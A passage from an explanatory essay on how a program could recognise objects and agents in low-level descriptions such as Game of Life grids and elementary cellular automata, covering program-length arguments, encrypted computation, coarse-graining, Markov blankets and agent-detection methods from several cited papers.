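The argument works only with enough data. With 150 grids, the report is only 2,400 bits long, and a list of answers takes no more space than the glider program. Putnam's own example, the sequence ABABABA, is far below this threshold. It takes seven bits to write down, so the length of the map gives no reason to reject the rock as an implementation of a two-state automaton. The simplicity requirement excludes rocks only when they are supposed to implement something complicated.

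The argument still holds if a recogniser makes a few errors. If it gets five of the 1,000 grids wrong, its author can add a list of corrections. Each correction takes about 10 bits to identify the grid and 16 to give the right answer, so all five take about 130 bits. Corrections therefore add little to the length of a recogniser that is nearly right, but they can make a bad one as long as a table.

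A report can also be simple by itself. If all 1,000 gliders had the same position and shape, a tiny program could ignore the grids, print the same answer every time, and always be correct. A measure suggested by a commenter on Manheim's essay accounts for this by dividing K(y given x) by K(y), the program length of the report on its own. The commenter was asking whether a sandstorm was really carrying out the processes of a meditator's nervous system, so x would describe the sand and y the nervous system. A ratio near zero would mean that the sand supplies most of the information, and a ratio near one that it supplies almost none. The ratio is about 1 for the noise. For the grids with randomly placed gliders, it is at most about 2,400/16,000, or 0.15, and it falls as the number of grids grows.

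The shortest program may still not be the one the author wanted. In the example, the only live cells on each grid belong to a glider. A program that reports where the live cells are and how they are arranged would get every answer right, and it might well be shorter than the glider program because it doesn't need to encode a glider's shape. But it would fail on any grid with other live cells. The counting argument rules out recognisers that classify noise as gliders. To rule out a recogniser that detects something correlated with gliders, the author needs test grids that contain one without the other.

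### Simple in which language?

Program length depends on the programming language, and a language can be rigged to make any given program short. Someone could take the 16,000-bit table for reading gliders out of noise, build it into a new language, and give it a one-letter name. In that language, the table would be a shorter recogniser than the glider program.

The trick only works for someone who has already seen the report. Every language has the same number of short programs, so choosing the language before placing the gliders still keeps the chance of saving k bits below 2⁻ᵏ. Petroncini's test applies to languages as well as maps. Aaronson makes a similar point about codes. Finding a number's prime factors is hard. It would be trivial if every number were written as a list of its prime factors, but that would not show that factoring is easy.

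Even in languages that aren't rigged to favour one recogniser, the same recogniser can have different lengths, but the difference is at most the length of a translator between the languages. If a translator takes 1,000 bits in each direction, switching languages can lengthen the shorter of two recognisers by at most 1,000 bits and shorten the longer by at most 1,000. A recogniser that is more than 2,000 bits shorter than another in one language is therefore shorter in both. The glider program is 13,600 bits shorter than the table, so it remains shorter after the switch, and the gap grows with every extra grid.

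A program that checks 22 squares for a glider and one that checks 25 may differ in length by only a few dozen bits. A language with a built-in command for "all squares that touch this shape" might make the first program shorter, while a language designed for comparing blocks might make the second shorter. Such a small difference is no evidence about which program captures what people mean by a glider. This problem usually remains after the absurd candidates are ruled out, because the remaining ones are all short.

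Bennett (2024) takes the doubt further in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that simplicity depends on how a rule is written, while success on new cases depends on what the rule does. In theory the two need not be connected, and any connection depends on how the system using the rule interprets it. Bennett agrees that simpler models do tend to succeed in practice. The counting argument supports trusting a short rule that has already passed a long test in a language chosen beforehand, but it doesn't show that the shortest untested rule is the best.

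Simplicity can also be measured using all the programs that compute a function, rather than only the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit, then adding up the weights of all the programs for the same function. A function therefore counts as simpler if many programs compute it. For example, 1,024 programs of 2,200 bits that compute the same function together weigh as much as one program of 2,190 bits. This measure would change the ranking of close rivals, but the table would still be too complex.

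No general method can find the shortest program for every function, so nobody can be sure that a given recogniser has no shorter equivalent. The argument requires only an upper bound on the minimum length, which any working recogniser provides. If a 2,400-bit program works, the shortest one is at most 2,400 bits long.

### Short programs that never finish

Program length does not measure running time. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* warns readers not to confuse algorithmic complexity with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs.

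Suppose someone wants to know whether a 64-by-64 grid could have come from a grid that contained a glider one step earlier. The present cells determine the answer, and a short program can find it. The program lists every possible grid, applies the law of the game to each, and runs the glider program on those that turn into the present one. But there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible grids, a number with 1,234 digits, so the program would not finish in any practical amount of time. Faster methods may exist, but they take more bits to write.

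The chess-playing waterfall has the same feature. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that finds perfect moves by checking every possible continuation. Because that program doesn't need the waterfall, length alone can't show whether the waterfall contributes anything. But Aaronson suggests that perfect play on an ordinary board would take roughly 10⁶⁰ steps. A chess-playing waterfall would be remarkable for providing the moves quickly, which is why his conjecture is about time and memory.

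A recogniser that an agent will use therefore has to be fast as well as short. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the base-two logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits, so doubling the running time adds one bit. This penalises slow programs only mildly. The running time of the program that lists every grid would add a little over 4,096 bits, but its total would still be well below that of a 16,000-bit table that gives its result immediately. In practice, an agent also needs an outright limit on the number of steps.

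Such a limit makes sense for a tool, but less clearly as a test of what exists, because a structure might exist and still be too well hidden for any fast program to find.

### Gliders behind encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, can hide a structure in this way. In a toy version, we can hide the number 5 by adding a secret 1,000, and hide 7 by adding a secret 3,000. A computer without either secret can add 1,005 to 3,007 and return 4,012. Someone who knows the secrets subtracts their sum, 4,000, and gets 12. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this from addition to any computation and are far more secure.

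A computer could run the Game of Life under such a scheme. Its owner encrypts a grid containing a glider and lets the machine run four steps of the game. Throughout, the machine's memory looks like noise to anyone without the key. When the owner decrypts the result, the glider has moved one square diagonally.

By the standard of length, the encrypted gliders are present in the grids, unlike the gliders in Putnam's rock. Suppose the scheme generates its key from a random 256-bit seed. A recogniser containing the seed, the decryption routine and the glider program has a fixed length, however many encrypted grids it has to read, so with enough grids it is far shorter than a table of answers. By the counting argument, real noise would almost never allow this. The 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds give at most that many ways to decrypt a given file, so the chance that any of them turns 1,000 grids of noise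 into a particular 16,000-bit report is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁷⁴⁴.

Someone who has lost the seed can still write a short recogniser that tries seeds one by one until the decrypted grids follow the law of the game. But it may need about 10⁷⁷ attempts, and nobody knows a much faster way to break the encryption.

In October 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor used encryption of this kind in an argument about minds. She assumes that a digital computer running the right program can be conscious. She argues that it should still be conscious if the program runs under homomorphic encryption with the key nearby, because the encryption only adds a layer of software between the program and the hardware. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't change this, however many times the move is repeated, so the computer should still be conscious when the key is a light year away. Destroying the key at that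 distance shouldn't change this either, since otherwise the mind would depend on a remote event that has no effect on it.

The result is a conscious mind that nobody can efficiently detect. Its mental states supervene on the physical state of the computer, but no efficient program can work them out from that state, even on a quantum computer. (A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.) Yet the mind itself knows what it is experiencing. Taylor describes this as the mind exceeding physics in terms of knowledge.

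Taylor then considers a complete account of reality, which might include more than physics does, and derives three possibilities. The mind's experiences might not be efficiently computable even from the complete account, in which case mind exceeds reality as well as physics. Reality might have more computing power than physics, as it might if our universe were a simulation running on a more powerful machine. Or reality might contain extra information, such as high-level facts that exist alongside the particles and don't have to be worked out from them. Taylor finds the first possibility the least intuitive and favours the other two, without much confidence in either one alone. Both of those contradict strict physicalism, the view that physics describes everything there is.

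One commenter compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to an observer, and working out that appearance from the particles may be hopelessly difficult, yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. On this view, Taylor has shown a limit on what outside observers can work out, not on what physics determines. She replied that rainbows aren't obviously hard in this sense. For example, it is fairly easy to read the current shape of a turbulent fluid from its particles, even though it isn't easy to predict its future. Encryption is a clear case, and she thinks any explanation of it would have to cover rainbows too.

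Another commenter saw nothing wrong with the first option and asked why efficiency should matter so much. Taylor answered that some process must produce a person's experiences. When people see the result of a hard computation, they assume the computation happened somewhere, and here there seems to be nowhere it could have happened. But the encrypted computer did run the mind's program, step by step. The hard computation is the decoding an outsider would have to do, and nothing in the story requires anyone to have done it.

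A third commenter suggested leaving consciousness out and imagining a simulated robot that keeps track of what its sensors detect. There are many possible maps from the machine's physical states to the robot's knowledge, and program length lets people set aside the absurd ones. Someone else worried that if minds can be encrypted, every string of bits must contain every mind under some decoding. This is Putnam's argument again, and whether it works depends on the size of the key. A key as long as the message can turn any string into any other string of the same length, just as an unrestricted map lets a rock count as anything, but a 256-bit seed can't do this for a longer message. Taylor answered by pointing to proposals that restrict interpretations to computationally realistic ones.

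The rainbow reply seems right about physicalism, since supervenience guarantees only that a function exists, not that it is fast to compute. Taylor's example is a bigger problem for recognisers. A recogniser should be both short and fast, and these requirements ordinarily go together, but in Taylor's example they conflict. An agent whose goal concerns minds has to decide what to do in such cases. If it limits its recogniser's running time, the recogniser will detect nobody in the encrypted computer. If Taylor's assumptions about consciousness are correct, that result is false, and an agent whose goal is to prevent suffering would overlook any suffering there.

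## Finding things without being told what to look for

A search for short, fast programs that run on Life grids would find one that recognises gliders. It would also find programs that report whether the number of live cells is odd or whether the top row is empty. Discovering gliders this way requires a test that separates the programs that correspond to things from all the others, using only the low-level states and how they change.

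Researchers have tried several criteria for finding things in a physical description without specifying them in advance. One keeps whatever shortens a description of the world, and another keeps whatever stands out from a predictable background. A third selects levels of description whose future states can be predicted from their own current states, and a fourth picks out boundaries.

Many of the experiments use universes even simpler than Life, called elementary cellular automata. Each is a single row of cells, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible states, and a rule gives 0 or 1 for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

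### Things that shorten the description

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it shortens the description, and a computer can use this as a test. It starts with a plain list of live cells and tries adding words to its vocabulary. It keeps a word if the total description gets shorter, including the bits needed to define the word.

On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, empty except for gliders, a position takes 20 bits, so listing a glider's five live cells takes 100. With a word for "glider", each one takes 20 bits for its position and 4 to pick one of sixteen patterns, which saves 76 bits. If the definition takes 2,200 bits, like the glider program printed earlier, the total saving first exceeds the length of the definition at the twenty-ninth glider. A more compact way of listing cells would raise that number, but the word would still shorten the description of a grid with enough gliders.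 A word for "a glider with a block 300 squares to its left" would save bits only if that arrangement occurred many times.

Patterns can have exceptions. Suppose a picture of 900 dots has black and white stripes, and someone flips a tenth of the dots at random. Recording which dots are wrong takes about 420 bits, so describing the stripes and the errors still takes far fewer bits than the 900 needed to list every dot. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, using the stripes saves nothing. Dennett accepts that one person may describe such data with a simple pattern and many exceptions while another uses a complicated pattern and few exceptions. If both descriptions save bits, he counts both patterns as real.

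In a world with exact laws, the shortest complete description of its history doesn't need to mention gliders. Suppose a Life grid starts at random and runs for a million steps. The first grid and the law determine every later grid, so together they are a complete record of the history. The first grid is random, so no vocabulary will shorten it by much. Thousands of gliders may appear later, but a word for them doesn't shorten the record at all. The word helps only someone who has a late grid without its history, who lacks the computing power to run the law on every cell, or who will accept an approximate account.

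*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) adopts this last option. It treats coarse-graining as lossy compression and requires the compressed description to remain predictive after most of the detail is discarded. This accounts for gliders, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable and which predictions matter, and neither decision follows from the grid.

### Things that stand out from the background

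*Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) starts from prediction at a single point. In an elementary automaton, influence spreads at most one cell per step. The cells that could have affected a given cell therefore form a triangle stretching back in time, called its past light cone. The cells it could affect form its future light cone.

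A past cone that goes back three steps contains 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 cells, counting the cell itself. The earliest seven determine the rest, so at most 128 different pasts can occur. The rule is exact, but the future remains uncertain because it also depends on cells outside the past cone.

The method records every past that occurs and how often each future follows it. Two pasts belong to the same group, called a local causal state, if they lead to the same futures with the same probabilities. Real records are finite, so the program can only estimate these probabilities. It takes the pasts in random order and compares each one with the existing groups. It adds the past to the first group whose estimated probabilities don't differ significantly from that past's, or starts a new group if there is no match.

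The program then labels every cell at every step with its group and scores each label by its rarity. A label that covers half the record scores 1 bit, and one that covers a thousandth scores about 10. Background regions repeat the same few labels, so they score low, and anything moving through them shows up as a trail of rare labels.

The filter clearly showed the particles in rule 110, which are small patterns that travel and collide like gliders. The same program, without adjustment, also showed the particles in rule 54, although the two rules have different backgrounds and different particles. Researchers made earlier filters for these automata by hand, one rule at a time. This filter also distinguished rule 22 from rule 146, although both look like noise to the eye. Rule 146 turned out to have regions separated by wandering walls.

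A rarity score doesn't distinguish one kind of particle from another. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, therefore use the labels themselves. They define a background as a region where the labels repeat at regular intervals in space and time. A structure is a patch that breaks this repetition, stays small and persists from one step to the next, though it may move.

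Under rule 54, the background alternates between rows of 0001 repeated and rows of 1110 repeated. The program found eight labels for it, four for each kind of row. Rule 110's background needs fourteen. The particles under rule 54 match the four types that earlier researchers had catalogued by another method. One stands still, two move in opposite directions, and the fourth forms when those two collide. The moving particles are hard to see in the raw cells because each is only a place where the background pattern shifts out of phase, and few people would have thought to write a recogniser for them.

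The method had more trouble with rule 18. In this rule's background, every second cell is 0 and the cells in between can be either 0 or 1, so it looks random. The program recovered the hidden checkerboard with two labels, but it needed past cones eight steps deep, which allow up to 131,072 pasts instead of 128. A particle here is a pair of 1s with an even number of 0s between them, which breaks the every-second-cell pattern. Removing the background labels left debris as well as particles, so Rupe and Crutchfield had to filter again using their definition of a structure. They leave the reason for the debris to later work.

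The program also depends on having a background to learn. Shalizi and colleagues note that their filter works best after the early steps, because particles are too common in those steps to count as rare. The program also requires a known layout of cells and a known maximum speed of influence. If a universe's file gave the bits in scrambled order, someone would have to recover the layout first.

Shalizi and colleagues tested a second filter on the same automata. It changes the cells around a point, reruns the automaton, and measures how far the effects spread. Damage to the background usually heals or stays confined, while damage to a particle changes much of what follows. Both filters pick out the particles of rule 110, but across all the cells their scores have a correlation of only 0.014. The filters disagree about the walls in rule 146. The walls score high on the first filter because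 they are hard to predict, but low on the second because the regions on either side determine how they move. The walls are therefore more important for predicting that world than for changing it.

### Levels that run by themselves

Another approach is to judge a whole level of description at once. Suppose forty gas molecules are in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. The full state records which chamber each molecule is in, so it has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. The number of molecules in the left chamber has only 41. If that number is 30, it falls by one with probability 0.75q and rises by one with probability 0.25q, so knowing which 30 molecules are on the left wouldn't improve a forecast of the count.

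Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use this model as an example of informational closure. Write X for the low-level process and Z for the coarse-grained one. The level Z is closed if

I(past of Z ; future of Z) = I(past of X ; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. They prove that closure in this sense is equivalent to a condition about causes: every difference in X's past that matters to Z's future already shows up in Z's past. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, compares this with software. Changing a program's code reliably changes what a computer does, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

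For an automaton with an exact rule, closure means that running the automaton and then merging its cells gives the same result as merging the cells first and then running a simpler automaton on them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched all 256 elementary rules for such merges. One of their examples is small enough to work by hand.

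Under rule 105, a cell is on at the next step if an even number of the three cells above it are on, meaning the cell itself and its two neighbours. Split the row into pairs, and replace each pair with 1 if its two cells match and 0 if they differ. Here is a row of twelve cells whose ends join up:

```
          cells                  do they match?
time 0    11 00 10 01 01 10      1 1 0 0 0 0
time 1    11 00 00 00 11 11
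time 2    01 01 11 10 10 00      0 0 1 0 0 1
```

The right-hand column follows its own rule, rule 150, in which a coarse cell is on after two steps if an odd number of the three coarse cells above it were on. For example, the third coarse cell had 1, 0 and 0 above it, so it turned on.

Some algebra shows that this always works. Count in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so that a sum is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. Rule 105 is then

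new xₙ = 1 + xₙ₋₁ + xₙ + xₙ₊₁.

Applying it twice gives four 1s, which cancel, and nine cell values. The cells next to xₙ each appear twice and cancel too. What remains is

xₙ after two steps = xₙ₋₂ + xₙ + xₙ₊₂.

So the left cell of each pair depends only on left cells, and the right cell only on right cells. Let m be 1 if a pair matches, so that m = 1 + left + right. Adding the equations for the two cells gives

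m after two steps = m of the pair before + m of this pair + m of the pair after,

which is rule 150. The four arrangements of a pair never have to appear in it.

But the same algebra shows that "the left cell of each pair" and "the right cell of each pair" are also closed levels that follow rule 150. There are fourteen ways to sort the four possible pairs into two non-empty classes labelled 0 and 1. Six of them are closed, and these are the three levels just described, each with two ways of assigning the labels. Closure rules out the other eight, such as "both cells are on", but gives no reason to prefer any one of the three levels.

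Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one closed coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They suspect that they found none for the other sixteen only because their search was too small. They could check every map from blocks of cells to two values only up to blocks of four, which have 65,534 such maps, while blocks of five have about 4.3 billion. Some of the results are useful. Rule 146 looks random, but if each block of three cells becomes 1 only when all three are 1, the coarse row follows rule 128, in which solid regions shrink from the edges. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic, and it has a closed coarse-graining whose cells stand for empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

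Other results are useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation using its particles. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report a closed level that marks each block of five cells 1 if the block is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse cell is 0 after the start. This level can be predicted perfectly from its own state, but it contains no trace of the particles.

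Rosas and colleagues identify more cases of this kind. If part of a system is pure noise, that part counts as a closed level, because neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each counts as a separate level. They address this by comparing the smallest machines that predict each level from its own past. For noise, the machine has a single state, so the level is trivial. Two copies have the same machine, so they count as one. The test also separates two automata in which a row's parity (whether it has an odd or even number of live cells) never changes after the first step. Rule 150 preserves the parity of the starting row, so the machine needs two states to record it. Rule 60 makes every row after the first even, so one state is enough.

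Large systems have too many possible merges to search exhaustively. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) offers a shortcut based on symmetries, which are rearrangements of a system that leave its dynamics unchanged. Merging all the states that a symmetry turns into one another gives a closed level. For example, swapping the names of two gas molecules doesn't change how the gas behaves, and merging all states that differ only by such swaps leaves only the number of molecules in each chamber. When a system has several symmetries, each combination of them gives a level, and the levels form a hierarchy.

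Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks, simple models of memory that settle into whichever stored pattern is closest to their starting state. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Levels based on the symmetries, such as "which letter, whatever its orientation", predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random merges with the same number of states.

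Shifting a whole Life grid sideways is also a symmetry if the edges wrap. Treating the shifted copies as equivalent gives Steinhart's notion of shape, but it applies to the entire grid at once, so it doesn't separate a glider from the block next to it.

Gliders fail strict closure, because a map that records only gliders can't predict a collision with a stray block. One response is to accept approximate closure, which again requires someone to set a tolerance. Another is to add the missing variables. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) starts with a quantity a person cares about and trains a neural network to find extra variables that close the description. In one model of a magnet, every atom affects every other equally, so the overall magnetisation is enough to predict how it will change. In the Ising model, atoms affect only their neighbours, so their arrangement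 matters and the network has to supply more variables. For a map of gliders, the extra variables would have to cover blocks and everything else a glider might hit. A network could supply these variables, but they might not match anything people have a name for.

### Things with a boundary

The essay about following a flower proposed looking for a boundary that lets little information out. The usual mathematical tool for this is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside:

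p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

A Markov blanket is a boundary between the inside and outside of a system. Once someone knows the blanket's state, they can learn nothing more about the outside by studying the inside. This idea is central to the free energy principle, which is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and describes anything that persists as having such a boundary.

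Blankets are too easy to find in the Game of Life to identify objects. Any region on the grid can be surrounded by a ring two squares thick, in which no square touches both the inside and the outside. So if the cells start out independent of one another, the inside and outside are independent given the ring's full history. A ring one square thick doesn't work because its squares respond to both sides at once, so the way they change reveals a connection between the two. The thicker ring is a blanket whether the region contains a glider, half a glider, or nothing.

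Beck and Ramstead (2025), who are proponents of the approach, make the same point about rows of cells in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Countless blankets exist because of how the cells connect, whatever the cells are doing. A fixed blanket also can't follow a flame or an organism that replaces its matter. Letting blankets move solves that problem but makes them even more numerous. Beck and Ramstead conclude that the theory needs another principle to select the right ones, and they choose simplicity.

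Their program takes measurements of many small elements over time. At each moment it labels every element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment, and it fits a simple set of equations to the three groups. An element's label can change as an object moves, but it can't change from object to environment without first changing to boundary. The program runs at least ten times from different starting points, and the researchers keep the solution with the best statistical score, which rewards simple dynamics as well as accuracy.

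The new program was tested on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a swing from one end to the other. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new program most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. Its second most common answer made the resting balls the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both are reasonable ways to divide up the toy, but they identify different parts of it as the object.

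On a burning fuse, the best solutions tracked the flame as the object, even though the matter in it kept changing. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but these scored worse. For a simulated cell, the researchers told the program to assume eleven objects. The program therefore finds objects without a list of shapes, but a person still has to choose the measurements and equations, and sometimes how many objects to expect.

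That dependence is central to a dispute in cognitive science. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Baltieri (2021) summarises a paper he wrote with Jelle Bruineberg and others. Markov blankets began as a tool for making inferences with a statistical model, and the paper objects to treating them as real boundaries between an agent and its environment without further argument. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary, argues that the loose definition of a blanket obscures the difference between learning by observing and learning by intervening. A thinker needs a representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions caused, and the commentary suggests that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that using blankets as statistical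 tools differs from treating them as real boundaries, but they see a continuum between the two.

Whether two things appear separate can depend on the choice of variables. The numbers rolled on a pair of dice are independent, so no third variable is needed to screen one off from the other. Their sum and difference contain the same information but are not independent, because they are always both odd or both even. Someone given only the sum and difference would not find two separate things. The cells are an obvious choice of variables in Life, but an agent that has learned its own model of the world may not have an obvious choice.

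The flower essay's proposal to minimise the information that escapes could help to choose among blankets. It would have to compare each boundary with slightly larger and smaller ones, so that a boundary cutting through a petal scores worse than one going around it. A simple minimum over all boundaries would always select an empty patch of grid, which has no information to leak.

### Where the criteria disagree

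All four approaches merge low-level states and check whether the lost detail matters. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes part of this shared structure explicit. It rewrites each of three existing theories, including the theory of causal states, as a map from low-level to high-level states and a strict or approximate closure condition. The theories differ in how they build the map and what they measure to evaluate it.

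Those differences change which things a search finds. The parity of a row under rule 150 is a perfectly closed level, but a filter that examines one light cone at a time can't detect it, because parity depends on every cell in the row. The same filter easily finds the travelling particles of rule 54, but a search for closed levels that merges fixed blocks of cells need not track them as they move from block to block. An empty patch of a Life grid has a Markov blanket, but naming it saves no bits, and its labels are the most common in the record.

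The encrypted gliders described earlier meet a different combination of the criteria. They pass the compression test, and the decrypted grids form a closed level because they follow the rules of Life exactly. But a filter that learns from light cones would detect only noise.

Even where the criteria agree, they pick out more kinds of object than the designer wanted. On an ordinary Life grid, blocks and gliders both recur often enough to be worth naming, stand out from empty space and have boundaries. An agent that was supposed to make gliders would have both on its list, and it couldn't tell from the grid which one its designer had in mind.

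## Recognising agents

Agents are harder to recognise by shape than blocks and gliders. People may call a bacterium, a chess program and a company setting its prices agents, although the three look nothing alike. What each one does depends on what would follow from it. A chess program moves its queen because the move leads towards checkmate, and it would have moved another piece if that had been better. A recogniser for agents therefore has to consider outcomes that never happened.

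Many goals require an AI to recognise agents. An AI meant to respect people's wishes must first find the people and work out what they want, and one meant to obey its programmers must distinguish them from everyone else.

### Goals that fit everything

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The strategy works well for people and chess computers, but anyone can apply it to anything. For example, a rock rolling down a hillside perfectly achieves a goal that is worth 1 if the rock rolls exactly as it does and 0 otherwise. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest that a rock could also have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also recall an older result that a goal that gives every outcome a value of zero fits every system, because no action is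 better than any other.

Counting bits shows what is wrong with these goals. Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices between two actions, with no obvious pattern. The goal "do exactly this" predicts every choice, but it takes about 1,000 bits to write down because it contains the whole list. The zero goal takes almost no bits to write down but predicts nothing, so recording the choices still takes 1,000 bits. A goal that takes 200 bits to write down and leaves 100 bits of the choices unexplained needs 300 bits in total, about 700 fewer than either. So a recogniser has to penalise a goal both for its complexity and for the actions it fails to predict.

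### Inferring goals by Bayes' rule

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) built both penalties into a definition meant for ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Formal versions usually start with a list of agents and their utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of the world, but a cellular automaton doesn't come with such a list.

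Oesterheld calls any finite set of cells, together with their values, a structure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a structure str, present at time i, has the utility function u is

P(u | str at i) = P(str at i | u) × P(u) / P(str at i).

For P(u), he suggests a prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions, so a goal tailored to the structure starts with a very low probability. P(str at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure at i. If very many structures would serve u equally well, each gets only a small share of the probability. So a structure doesn't count as wanting disorder to increase just because disorder increases around it, since that would have happened anyway.

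The value of a whole history h is then

Σ P(u | str at i) × u(h),

summed over all times, all structures and all utility functions. The formula never decides which structures are agents. Half a glider and a patch of empty grid each get a term in the sum. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures having a high probability only for constant utility functions, which add the same amount to every history and so make no difference to which is best.

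A grid of 64 by 64 cells contains 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sets of cells at every step. If the formula gives most of them even a slight probability of having preferences, together they could outweigh everything people would call an agent. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents might dominate the sum, and the formula can't be computed to check. The formula also leaves open how to compare one agent's preferences with another's. The functions u and 2u express the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum.

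### Agent or device

A goal can save bits without being the right explanation. A falling stone reaches the ground, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore make goals compete with mechanisms. In their terms, a device follows a rule that turns its inputs and past actions into its next action. An agent takes whichever action best serves its goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

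P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the same average over possible devices. Each goal and each device is weighted by its prior probability.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it chose each move from a lookup table, based on its last move and what was in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. If it was an agent, it was trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. The odds favoured an agent by roughly 100,000 to one even when it took 66 steps to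 reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain as a series of reactions.

The result depends heavily on which hypotheses are allowed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method favoured the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one when agents could have only a single fixed goal, but favoured the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one when agents could change their goals. For 100 random moves, it assigned a 92 percent probability to the device hypothesis, although giving each of the four possible moves an equal chance would have predicted them better than either hypothesis did.

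Measuring simplicity by program length alone also causes a problem. Any agent can be redescribed as a device by combining its goal with a planning program, so the agent hypothesis can be simpler by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for their running time as well. But agents would then incur no penalty for planning, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length, though the theory doesn't require a factor of two.

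They regard a thermostat as a borderline case. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees and on at 20, and otherwise leaves it alone:

```
temperature   20   21   22   23   24   23   22   21   20
heater        on   on   on   on   off  off  off  off  on
```

Described as a device, this is a table with six entries, one for each combination of the heater's state and a reading of "cold" (20 or below), "warm" (24 or above) or neither. The goal "keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees" explains little, because at every moment in the cycle either action would keep the room in that range. The goal "keep it between 20 and 24 and switch as rarely as possible" predicts every step. Both this second goal and the table are short, and which is shorter could easily depend on the language used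 to describe them.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water perfectly, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method might count the rock as an agent, because the method looks only at what a system actually does. They add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, there is nothing to compress.

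Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. Left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will switch. It would also switch if the cheese were usually on the left.

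Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. An experimenter varies each part of the system in turn, holding the rest fixed, and records which changes affect the policy. Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was, so its position is only a means. The cheese matters to it directly, because the policy would respond to the cheese's location even if the cheese led to nothing else.

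The procedure provably identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes. If two agents share a goal, as a person and a robot assistant might, one of the assumptions fails and the procedure merges them into one agent.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, whose policies are fixed after training. An AI that could read about the change and act on it would pass the test by itself, as a person would.

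Including the creation process makes sense of simple agents but makes a recogniser harder to write. A thermostat's designers, for example, may have died years ago, and the present state of the room may contain no record of them.

### States that can be read as beliefs

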